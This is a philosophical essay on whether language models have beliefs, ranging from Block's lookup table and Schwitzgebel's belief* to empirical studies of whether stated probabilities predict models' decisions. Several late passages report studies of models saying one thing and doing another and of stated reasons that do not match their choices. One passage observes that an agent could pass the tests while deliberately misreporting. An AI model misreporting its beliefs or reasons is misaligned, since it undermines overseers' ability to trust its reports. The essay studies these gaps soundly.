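Some lookup tables are small enough to build. Chess programs can look up a perfect move in almost any position with seven pieces or fewer, and we can often predict their play by assuming that they want to win. Success therefore has to cover a wide range of situations to show that a system isn't using a table. Anything that can talk freely and get around in the world meets that standard, so in practice Block's example gives us little reason to doubt that it has beliefs.

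Dennett's second reply is that using a table can be a sign of intelligence. Navigators take tables of solved problems to sea so they won't have to do the trigonometry there. If Oscar Wilde had spent his nights preparing witty answers to things people might say, the wit would still have been his. A giant table of good replies would likewise be the work of some intelligent agent, though we might not be able to tell which one.

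Dennett's point about Wilde is persuasive about wit but not about belief. Suppose someone tells the machine that her dog died this morning, and from then on it replies as if it believed her. The programmers never believed that her dog had died. They only worked out, perhaps years before she was born, what to say to a person whose dog had died. So if anything has the belief, it is the machine, and Dennett's point doesn't show whether it does.

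### A body controlled from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. Byrne recounts in *Interpretivism* that the computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given each possible history and present stimulation. The body therefore behaves just as a human would in any situation. Peacocke holds that it has no beliefs and is "just a Martian marionette".

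Byrne finds this verdict debatable and thinks the Martian setting is misleading. He says that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull shouldn't change our opinion of the body's mental life. Peacocke's example would then be much the same as Block's robot, so all three theorists would have to give the same answers as before.

Remote control makes it less clear which thing has the dispositions. A two-way radio gives sensible replies as long as there is a sensible person at the other end, but Block notes that the radio itself has no ability to reply sensibly. He also mentions a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's wider dispositions would show that he lacks a grandmaster's ability, because he could not play at that level against either one alone. Peacocke's body would similarly collapse if it lost contact with the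 computer on Mars. But people also collapse without their brains, so this suggests only that the computer is part of the believer, if there is a believer.

The case changes if a live Martian, rather than a list, operates the body. The body announces that there is beer in the fridge, but the Martian may believe only that a human would say so. A real-patterns theorist can treat the Martian as the agent, and so predict both what the body does and what will happen if the Martian gets bored. A dispositionalist who counts experiences among the relevant dispositions can point out that nobody feels the body's apparent surprise at an empty fridge. A behavioural dispositionalist may have to accept that the Martian and the body together make up a second believer, whose opinions the Martian doesn't share. That result is odd, but less troubling than attributing beliefs to a list, because the system at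 least includes a thinker.

She could try to avoid it by adding that a believer must not be under another thinker's control. Byrne shows why this condition can't be part of a definition of belief. To apply it, we would have to know whether the Martians were thinkers, and they might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians.

### Adding a condition about what is inside

Following the philosopher William Child, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two forms of interpretationism. On the pure form, a system has certain beliefs if one can interpret it as having them. On the supplemented form, this is enough only if certain background conditions also hold.

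Not every such condition concerns architecture. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is Dennett's requirement that belief talk explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This requirement excludes simple thermostats by comparing descriptions of them. Unlike a ban on lookup tables, it doesn't rule out any kind of machinery in advance.

Dennett proposed a condition of this second sort in 1978, commenting on an early version of Block's paper. He suggested that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning that the resources it needs don't multiply with every step added to the task. Block replied that this concedes his point, because intelligence then depends partly on inner processing. Strictly speaking, Block is right. If the condition also applies to belief, two robots could have exactly the same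 dispositions while only one of them has beliefs, and no one who considers architecture wholly irrelevant can accept that.

The concession is small, though. Block himself says that ruling out one kind of process doesn't mean requiring any other. He imagines Martians who trade with us and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The ban doesn't help eliminativists either, because Network A isn't a lookup table. It gave correct answers for some sentences outside its training set, which it could do because it uses the same weights for many sentences. A lookup table, by contrast, stores each conversation separately, so one could delete any of them without affecting the rest.

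Block's more worrying objection is that the ban is ad hoc and that other counterexamples will follow. He describes a robot whose computer works out your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another whose computer applies a complete theory of your psychology. Neither need involve an exponential explosion, but he thinks both are arguably unintelligent. If a supplemented interpretationist had to exclude these robots too, little would remain of her indifference to architecture. But Block admits that he has only sketched the case against them, and it is much weaker than the case against the table. A computer that applies a complete theory of your psychology has to keep track of everything your mind does, which takes complex processing.

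She still needs a reason to draw the line at the lookup table. Block says that it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but he can't say much about what this richness is. He thinks a table that came together by accident would be just as unintelligent, so the problem isn't that the answers came from someone else. A more definite reason is that the table's responses share almost no machinery. When Joe tells one guest that there is beer in the fridge and offers a bottle to another, the two actions presumably share a cause. In the robot, they come from separate entries, and nothing inside it keeps them consistent.

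One could therefore require that a believer use much of the same machinery for many different responses. This condition would exclude the table but allow Network A's way of storing information, along with maps and inner sentences. A slightly stronger condition, that each belief have its own common cause, would reintroduce propositional modularity. A supplemented interpretationist can consistently accept the weaker condition and reject the stronger one, but she has to distinguish them.

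A dispositionalist could also impose no condition at all and accept that the robot has beliefs. This seems less absurd if we imagine neuroscientists discovering that people work by looking up answers in a table, since few of us would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Block isn't sure what he would say in that case. He suggests that if "intelligence" refers to whatever process goes on in humans, the discovery would force him to call his machine intelligent, but because humans don't actually work this way, he can still deny that it is. The same reply works for belief only if "belief" refers to an underlying nature, as "tiger" does, and dispositionalists deny that it does. They can therefore reject even the ban on tables, if they are willing to count a robot that could never exist as a believer.

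## What the two accounts imply about language models

Block's lookup table is hypothetical, but language models are real, and they answer questions so well that a theory based on behaviour might imply they have millions of beliefs. Some philosophers would take that as a reason to reject the theory. However, not every version of the two accounts has this implication, and how much belief each version attributes to models depends on what they do when questions are less direct.

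### Three verdicts

A behavioural dispositionalist first has to decide which behaviour counts. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires dispositions to move and act in the world we share, robots might have beliefs but a model that only produces text never could. If dispositions to say things are enough, such a model might qualify, perhaps by passing a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages.

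Requiring bodily action for belief seems too strict. Someone who believes that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table shows it almost entirely in what she says and writes. The belief that there is beer in the fridge is more closely tied to actions such as opening the fridge, but a language model might be excused from these because it has no body, just as a paralysed person is excused. Some models can also act through machines. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. This Google system connects a language model to a robot arm, which can pick out a bag of potato chips from other things on a counter when a user asks for it.

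If experience is part of the profile, whether models have beliefs depends on whether they are conscious. Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and most of the public think no AI system is conscious. He expects this agreement to break down and doubts that anyone could soon restore it, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that somebody can reasonably reject. A model without experiences would be an in-between believer at best, in the present sense of "believer". Unlike Juliet, whose dispositions conflict on one subject, it would lack experiential dispositions on every subject.

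Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this version "wide" dispositionalism and prefer a "narrow" one that leaves experience out. They argue that if aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. That is plausible, but people who seriously doubted that the aliens were conscious might also doubt that the aliens really believed anything.

Interpretationism doesn't require a believer to have experience or a body, but an interpretationist can't tell from her theory alone whether language models have beliefs. She also needs to know how the models behave and how well other descriptions predict that behavior.

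### Belief with an asterisk

Even people who are sure that models aren't conscious will want to tell one another how a model is likely to respond, and "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" is a convenient way to do so. Schwitzgebel offers the term belief\* for this purpose. On his account, a language model believes\* a claim if it roughly meets five conditions:

1. When someone asks directly about the claim, the model consistently asserts it or something to the same effect.
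2. It frequently asserts the claim when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing, such as an answer that the claim supports.
3. It rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies anything that plainly follows from it and the model's other beliefs\*.
4. When the claim and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to the text ahead, the model commonly asserts that too, or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later.
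5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim turns up.

The fourth condition mentions an inner state, but architecture is still irrelevant, because any state that helps produce the right output satisfies it, wherever that state is in the network. None of the conditions has an exact threshold, which Schwitzgebel regards as a strength because words for personality traits are vague in the same way. He suggests ascribing a belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

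In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. This breaks the third condition within a single reply. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs, sometimes ranked eggs above waffles, and sometimes refused to choose. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs\* on these matters, though he found models much more consistent about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

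Far more capable models have since replaced both, so the examples are now more useful for illustrating the conditions than for showing what models believe\*. The waffle example is also a poor test, because a person who liked both options equally might give different answers on different days, and we would conclude only that she had no firm opinion.

A steady enough model would then be a clear case of belief\* and at best an in-between case of belief. Schwitzgebel expects people to tire of the asterisk and drop it, so that "belief" comes to mean what "belief\*" means now. People could still disagree about whether models are conscious, but they would need a different word to express that disagreement.

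### Agents with a written memory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the bolder claim that "all viable" narrow dispositionalist and interpretationist theories count language agents as believers. A language agent is a language model inside a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each agent starts with a written account of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations in a file, then uses the model to pick out the important entries, generalise from them and write a plan for the day.

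One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its planning. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

This is good evidence that the agent has much of the profile of someone who wants to hold a party. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for one of its beliefs is a sentence in its memory file, together with the dispositions that go with it. A file of sentences that can be deleted one by one is about as close as a real system comes to the "belief box" that Schwitzgebel rejects, so propositional modularity may well be true of the Smallville agents. A dispositionalist can say that the sentences matter only because of what they dispose the agent to do, and that a sentence the program never retrieved would be like the sentence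 about giraffes in Andi's brain. Still, the argument doesn't automatically extend to a language model that has no such file.

The claim about "all viable" theories is also broader than the example can support. A theory that required action in the physical world would exclude the residents of Smallville, and one that required stable dispositions would need evidence of how the residents behave when circumstances change. Calling such theories unviable would take a separate argument.

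### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models may have beliefs even without an agent program. Their opponents hold that a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald think much of the new text a model produces could get its meaning similarly, since the words come from human writing and the model reliably preserves what makes that writing intelligible.

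Invented names are harder to explain this way. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had called him that before. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture from typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture with those names. They expected models to be able to do this but did not test it.

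Lederman and Mahowald find problems with tracing the meaning of the name "Marion Starlight" to any of the people who built the model, trained it, wrote the prompt or read the result. If a random process happened to produce the same prompt, for example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, even though no user had intended anything. It is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, the success of that explanation is direct evidence that the model has intentions, and beliefs and desires along with them.

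How successful it is depends on the model's later answers. If the model is using "Starlight" for Robespierre, those answers should include that Starlight was born in Arras and trained as a lawyer. There is some reason for doubt, because GPT-4's description also credits Starlight with "a famous pamphlet" on behalf of the third estate. That fits the Abbé Sieyès better, and he outlived the Revolution by decades. The description doesn't name Robespierre, so later answers could fit someone else. The example shows what kind of evidence to collect but provides little of it.

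Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs. To see how large the change might be, suppose someone thinks interpretationism is 30 per cent likely to be true and that, if it is, invented names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 50 to 80 per cent. If it is false, she puts the probability at 10 per cent with or without the invented names. Her overall confidence rises from 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 per cent. Most of her remaining doubt comes from her doubt about interpretationism, which more examples of this kind won't remove. Lederman and Mahowald also remark that rabbits and spiders have beliefs, so the conclusion is less dramatic than it may sound.

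### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They don't think lacking a body rules out beliefs, because a person who could act only by typing could still have them.

Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Mei and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after playing the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when their plans fail. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a particular file and wants the tests to pass.

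Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations. The user sets the agent's goals, each session begins without any memory of earlier ones, and training may create only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, not a coherent set of goals. The first two aren't very damaging. An employee may take her goals from her manager and still have beliefs about how to achieve them, and a man who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. The agents in Smallville also do keep memories from one day to the next. The third reservation is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist needs to know what an agent is trying to do before she can work out what it believes. If a small change of wording gives the agent a different apparent goal, she can predict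 very little from her interpretation.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the argument in *How LLMs Might Think*, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusions. According to Stoljar and Zhang, a language model's starting beliefs would all be about statistical patterns in words. Such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world, much as you wouldn't learn anything about France just by learning which words usually follow "the capital of France is".

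Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers are rational. They argue that a system that reasons badly must still be thinking, since a teacher who marks an inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Their argument holds for any single inference, but Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system that never gets anything right. An interpretationist should agree with them that there would be no reason to ascribe beliefs to such a system.

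Their other premise is more doubtful, because it assumes that a model's evidence can only be about words. Suppose someone tells an instance that Henry's keys are in the refrigerator, and it then advises Henry to look there. On both accounts, what its beliefs are about depends on which beliefs fit its behaviour. A belief about keys fits this behaviour far better than a belief about word frequencies.

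Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that predicts the next word is bound to make incoherent probability judgements. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain are each 60 per cent likely would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. But people make incoherent judgements too, and often rate two things as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. If incoherence ruled out belief, nearly everyone would lack beliefs.

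Gottlieb and colleagues propose that language models, if they think at all, think only by association. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell of it, even if she learns that the real cause was poison. Reasons don't break such a link, but repeated exposure without the sickness does, as does pairing the food with something pleasant. They compare repeated exposure to further training. A model that had learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after training on enough other text. They compare pairing the food with something pleasant to fine-tuning in which people reward or penalise the model's replies.

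They admit that conversation is the trickiest case but hold that even it doesn't change a model's transitions rationally. That is hard to reconcile with how models respond to new information. If someone tells an instance that Joe's roommate drank the last beer, that remark alone can change its answers to many different questions. The lutefisk eater doesn't respond to information this way. Even if every step inside the model were associative, a dispositionalist could still ascribe beliefs to it.

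### Looking inside

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence. He criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Such tests work for children, he argues, because we already know that a child's brain is much like an adult's. We don't know this about a network trained on vast amounts of internet text, so its success might be mimicry. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof, was reading unconscious cues from people who knew the answers.

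Hans is an odd example to use in favour of looking inside, because his investigators exposed him with behavioural tests. They fitted him with blinkers and had people who didn't know the answers ask the questions. Grzankowski accepts this and relies more on an octopus that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined in 2020. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer them itself. It doesn't know what a coconut is, and its replies don't depend on what the signals mean.

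In another part of the story, one islander invents a catapult and talks about it. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, sceptics claim that the octopus could not predict how the catapult would work. If so, its dispositions have a gap that anyone on the islands could find. If it could give good advice about catapults and everything else the islanders mentioned, it would be much less obvious that it understood nothing.

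Grzankowski is hopeful about language models. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he suggests that an inner state represents something if it reliably occurs along with that thing and the system has come to use it for that reason. Training could give a network such states. A well-known candidate comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board. They then trained a smaller program, called a probe, to read the board from the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe misread only 1.7 per cent of the squares, and that the model did just as well in games with an opening that researchers had left out of its training, which memorised games can't explain.

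Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of belief will be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have limited evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers can't interpret what they find inside without observing behaviour. A probe that seems to detect which statements a model represents as true might instead be detecting which ones experts widely believe. It also can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A barrister may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it. An accepted claim can guide action and fit with other claims just as a belief does. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since belief responds to evidence while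 acceptance varies with what is at stake.

This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that beliefs are dispositions. A virus is distinct from the symptoms it causes, even though doctors may need to observe those symptoms to find out what the virus does.

### Only continuing the text

Many people who deny that models have beliefs say that a model only continues text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models write from learned associations, and that the result looks like a search for the best explanation because the human texts they learned from contain such reasoning. Others, including Murray Shanahan, compare a model to an actor whose character has opinions. If either description predicted a model's behaviour as well as belief ascriptions do and was no more complicated, an interpretationist would have no reason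 to ascribe beliefs.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) doubt that describing a model as predicting the next token competes with describing it as having beliefs. Most people accept that neurons explain what we do and still think that our beliefs explain it too. Likewise, a model may have learned to solve logic problems because doing so helps it predict the next word in text such as "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". They add that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, so we can't use it to predict what a model will say.

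A more specific version of the description does make some good predictions. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when the riddle made it clear that the mother had died in the crash. Someone who thought of the model as continuing familiar text in the familiar way could have predicted this mistake, unlike someone who assumed that the model believed what it had just read. People make similar mistakes, as Grzankowski and colleagues note. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although Noah built the Ark. So the mistake is compatible with having beliefs, but predicting it is still a success for the rival description.

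The rival description does less well with Henry's keys, because the training text doesn't mention where this Henry left them. To predict how the conversation will continue, we have to ask what someone who believed the keys were in the refrigerator would write. Similarly, we predict an improvising actor's next line by asking what the character believes. In such cases the rival description still relies on a belief ascription, but assigns the belief to an imagined writer or character.

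Belief ascriptions predict a model's answers better than the rival description when the model has to combine facts in a new way, but worse when a question closely resembles a familiar text and differs in some detail that matters. Researchers can measure which kind of case is more common.

Not every mistake counts against belief, either. Models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. This reasonably excuses the mistake, as poor eyesight would excuse a person's misreading. It would not excuse Claude's answer about manganese, since tokens don't prevent a model from giving iron the same atomic number twice.

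Grzankowski and colleagues end with a view they call modest inflationism, on which we may attribute beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these in an undemanding way, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Their example of an undemanding theory is Fodor's representationalism, though a dispositionalist would consider it quite demanding. She can still agree that even if belief is easy to have, it doesn't follow that consciousness is.

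### A few questions and a whole profile

A program that answered yes-or-no questions at random would get three out of three right one time in eight, but at least eighteen out of twenty only about once in 5,000 attempts, so a longer test rules out luck. But if all twenty questions are ways of asking for the capital of France, a program could still pass by having memorised one sentence. The model that researchers altered to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome had only part of the profile, and more questions about where the tower is would not have revealed which part was missing.

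It is much harder to respond well in situations that have little in common apart from the belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that assists a nurse and believes\* that the pills are in a certain drawer. It goes to that drawer when a patient needs them, and tells anyone who asks that they are there. If someone has secretly moved them, it still goes to the drawer first. Then it asks whether somebody moved them and searches for them or calls for help, instead of holding out an empty hand to the patient.

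## Experiments on whether ascribing beliefs predicts a model's behaviour

A robot like Schwitzgebel's nurse's assistant would let researchers check many kinds of behaviour against a single ascribed belief. A language model mostly produces text, but researchers can ask it to do different things with the same claim, such as estimate its probability, bet on it, or make a decision that depends on it. If ascribing a degree of belief to the model is useful, researchers should be able to predict some of these responses from the others.

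### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models in this way, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In kidney-disease screening, the model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and so on, without learning whether the patient has the disease.
- In Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the model reads a transcript and has to judge one particular player.
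- In forecasting, the model reads two versions of a social-science survey experiment and has to judge whether the first will produce a higher average response than the second.

Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three were questions about how likely the claim was, to be answered with a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges, respectively. The other thirteen required a decision between two options. One of these was a simple question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve formed four matched sets of three.

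One set of three prompts used a ratio of 2. One prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. Another offered a bet that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. The third asked whether to screen if missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person. An agent who cares only about average results should give the same answer to all three. With a ratio of *r* and a degree of belief *p*, the bet is worth taking when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The same inequality determines whether not screening would be worse on average than screening.

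| Degree of belief | 33.3% threshold | Average result of the bet | Average cost of not screening | Average cost of screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Not reached | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 40% | Reached | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model should therefore decline both the screening and the bet at 30 per cent, and accept both at 40 per cent. The other sets used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

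### Why the hidden number needs limits

Smolin and Wilder suppose that for each case there is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They relate it to each decision by the formula

log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × (log-odds of *z*),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and β must be positive. The values of α and β can differ from one decision to another. Together they set the threshold, which is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, while β alone determines how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose that the threshold is one third. If β is 3, the model says yes 39 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 70 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.4. If β is 20, these figures become 4 per cent and over 99 per cent.

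Without such limits, a single number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns, so one could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assign one pattern to each. The number would then reproduce every answer, but only as a code name for the whole list, much like a system with a separate name for each of Dennett's possible frames. Smolin and Wilder's formula is far more restrictive because a higher *z* can only make each yes more likely. A model that screened patients at 10 and 90 per cent but not at 50 per cent would therefore fit it badly. If every decision switched sharply at its own threshold, *z* could produce at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns.

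Wilder gives a more general reason for such limits in a blog post. Any behaviour looks rational if we can ascribe bizarre enough beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together. Dennett's assumption of rationality provides such a standard when he interprets people.

### How well one number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and used the rest to fit the formula to each model. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

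They measured success partly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers (R-squared). The predictions were much less accurate for small models, which were still more likely to say yes when *z* was higher, but the relation was weak and noisy.

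The formula also predicted capable models' decisions on new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of it to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and error costs) and used it to predict decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the other. For the best models, R-squared in these tests was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

This transfer is better evidence of belief than the high scores alone. A simple calculator could fit the one-number formula perfectly by turning a patient's age and medical history into a risk of kidney disease and comparing that risk with thirteen thresholds. Ascribing beliefs to it would add no more than ascribing them to a thermostat. The same relation between *z* and action held in both domains, whereas the calculator's formula for kidney risk would be no help with Werewolf.

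Smolin and Wilder did not compare their predictions with those of a rival description, such as one on which the model simply continues familiar text in the familiar way. They also did not include trick cases like the altered surgeon riddle, where that description predicted some models' mistakes. Their results show that belief ascriptions predict ordinary decisions well, but they do not show how often such predictions would fail on questions designed to mislead.

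They also tried adding a second hidden number. Describing an in-between believer like Juliet well would take two numbers, one for what she says about race and another for how she treats her students. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, the second number made almost no difference to the predictions. Capable models therefore showed no sign of consistently stating one opinion and acting on another. The same result for weak models suggests that their inconsistency was mostly noise rather than a conflict between two steady opinions.

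In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give over 0.86.

Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before acting on an equivalent threshold, though such differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. The differences are compatible with the main analysis because it fits each decision separately, just as we can predict a cautious gambler once we know what odds she requires. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though not ones that work exactly like probabilities.

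### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), again including Wilder, set a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked whether the probability a model states could itself be the belief behind its decisions, instead of inferring a hidden number from many answers.

If it is, the decision should give us no more information about the patient once we know the stated probability. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 40 per cent of those it diagnosed are ill but only 20 per cent of the others are, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. An agent that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the model's choices shift, as the stated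 probability rises, towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

These tests don't require knowing the model's preferences, but they do assume that those preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If preferences could depend on every detail of the case, any decision would be rational under some set of preferences.

They applied the tests to four medical tasks and four model settings, including GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. All 16 combinations failed the first test. The failures were fairly small for the stronger models, where knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were too close to call, and one clearly failed.

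A doctor who puts two patients at "about 30 per cent" may still be slightly more worried about one of them, so the stated number can be a rough summary of a real belief. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this reading, because when they inferred *z* from all 16 answers, the decisions of capable models contained little further information about the truth. But passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

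The gap was much wider in older models. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed each model the odds in a prediction market and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. In every setting, each model placed at most 79 per cent of its bets on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

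The reversals are hard to explain even if a model revised its estimate after seeing the market odds. A person who thinks an event 70 per cent likely, and learns that the market puts it at 30 per cent, might lower her estimate to 50, but she should still bet that it will happen, only less. Something consistent governed the bets, though the model's stated confidence did not capture it. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the model was supposed to value extra winnings, the directions of its bets in the two versions had a correlation of about 90 per cent.

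Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both probably contribute. Their measures of confidence may be poor, or the models may have no fixed confidence that guides everything they do. If the measures are at fault, an interpretationist can infer beliefs from the bets, but a dispositionalist can't set the statements aside as easily, because sincere statements are part of the dispositional profile. To a dispositionalist, a model that consistently says one thing and bets on another looks like an in-between case of belief.

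Other work supports some caution about stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often described their uncertainty accurately but didn't become more careful when errors carried severe penalties. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model did adjust its decisions to how serious an error would be, so newer models may have partly overcome this weakness. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals of confidence in 30 models and found only weak agreement. On a dispositional or real-patterns account, the internal signal counts as the real belief only if it predicts the model's other behaviour better than the statement does.

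### Choices and the reasons given for them

People may act on the same belief about what to do for different reasons, and they can usually say what those reasons are. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) examined whether models can also state their reasons. They asked models which of two imaginary drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, would do most for patients over five years. The models then had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni also set similar problems about public policies and software.

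For each model, Freedman and Toni used its choices on 400 problems to estimate a weight for each attribute. To predict a new choice, they multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute and added the results. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and otherwise the same. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This is the predicted log-odds of choosing A, which is equivalent to a 38 per cent chance. The formula therefore predicts B and identifies safety as the attribute that drove the choice.

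These formulas predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. Formulas that gave every attribute the same weight did clearly worse, so the models were not just counting advantages. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models hardly ever named it. But the attribute the model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0 per cent of the time.

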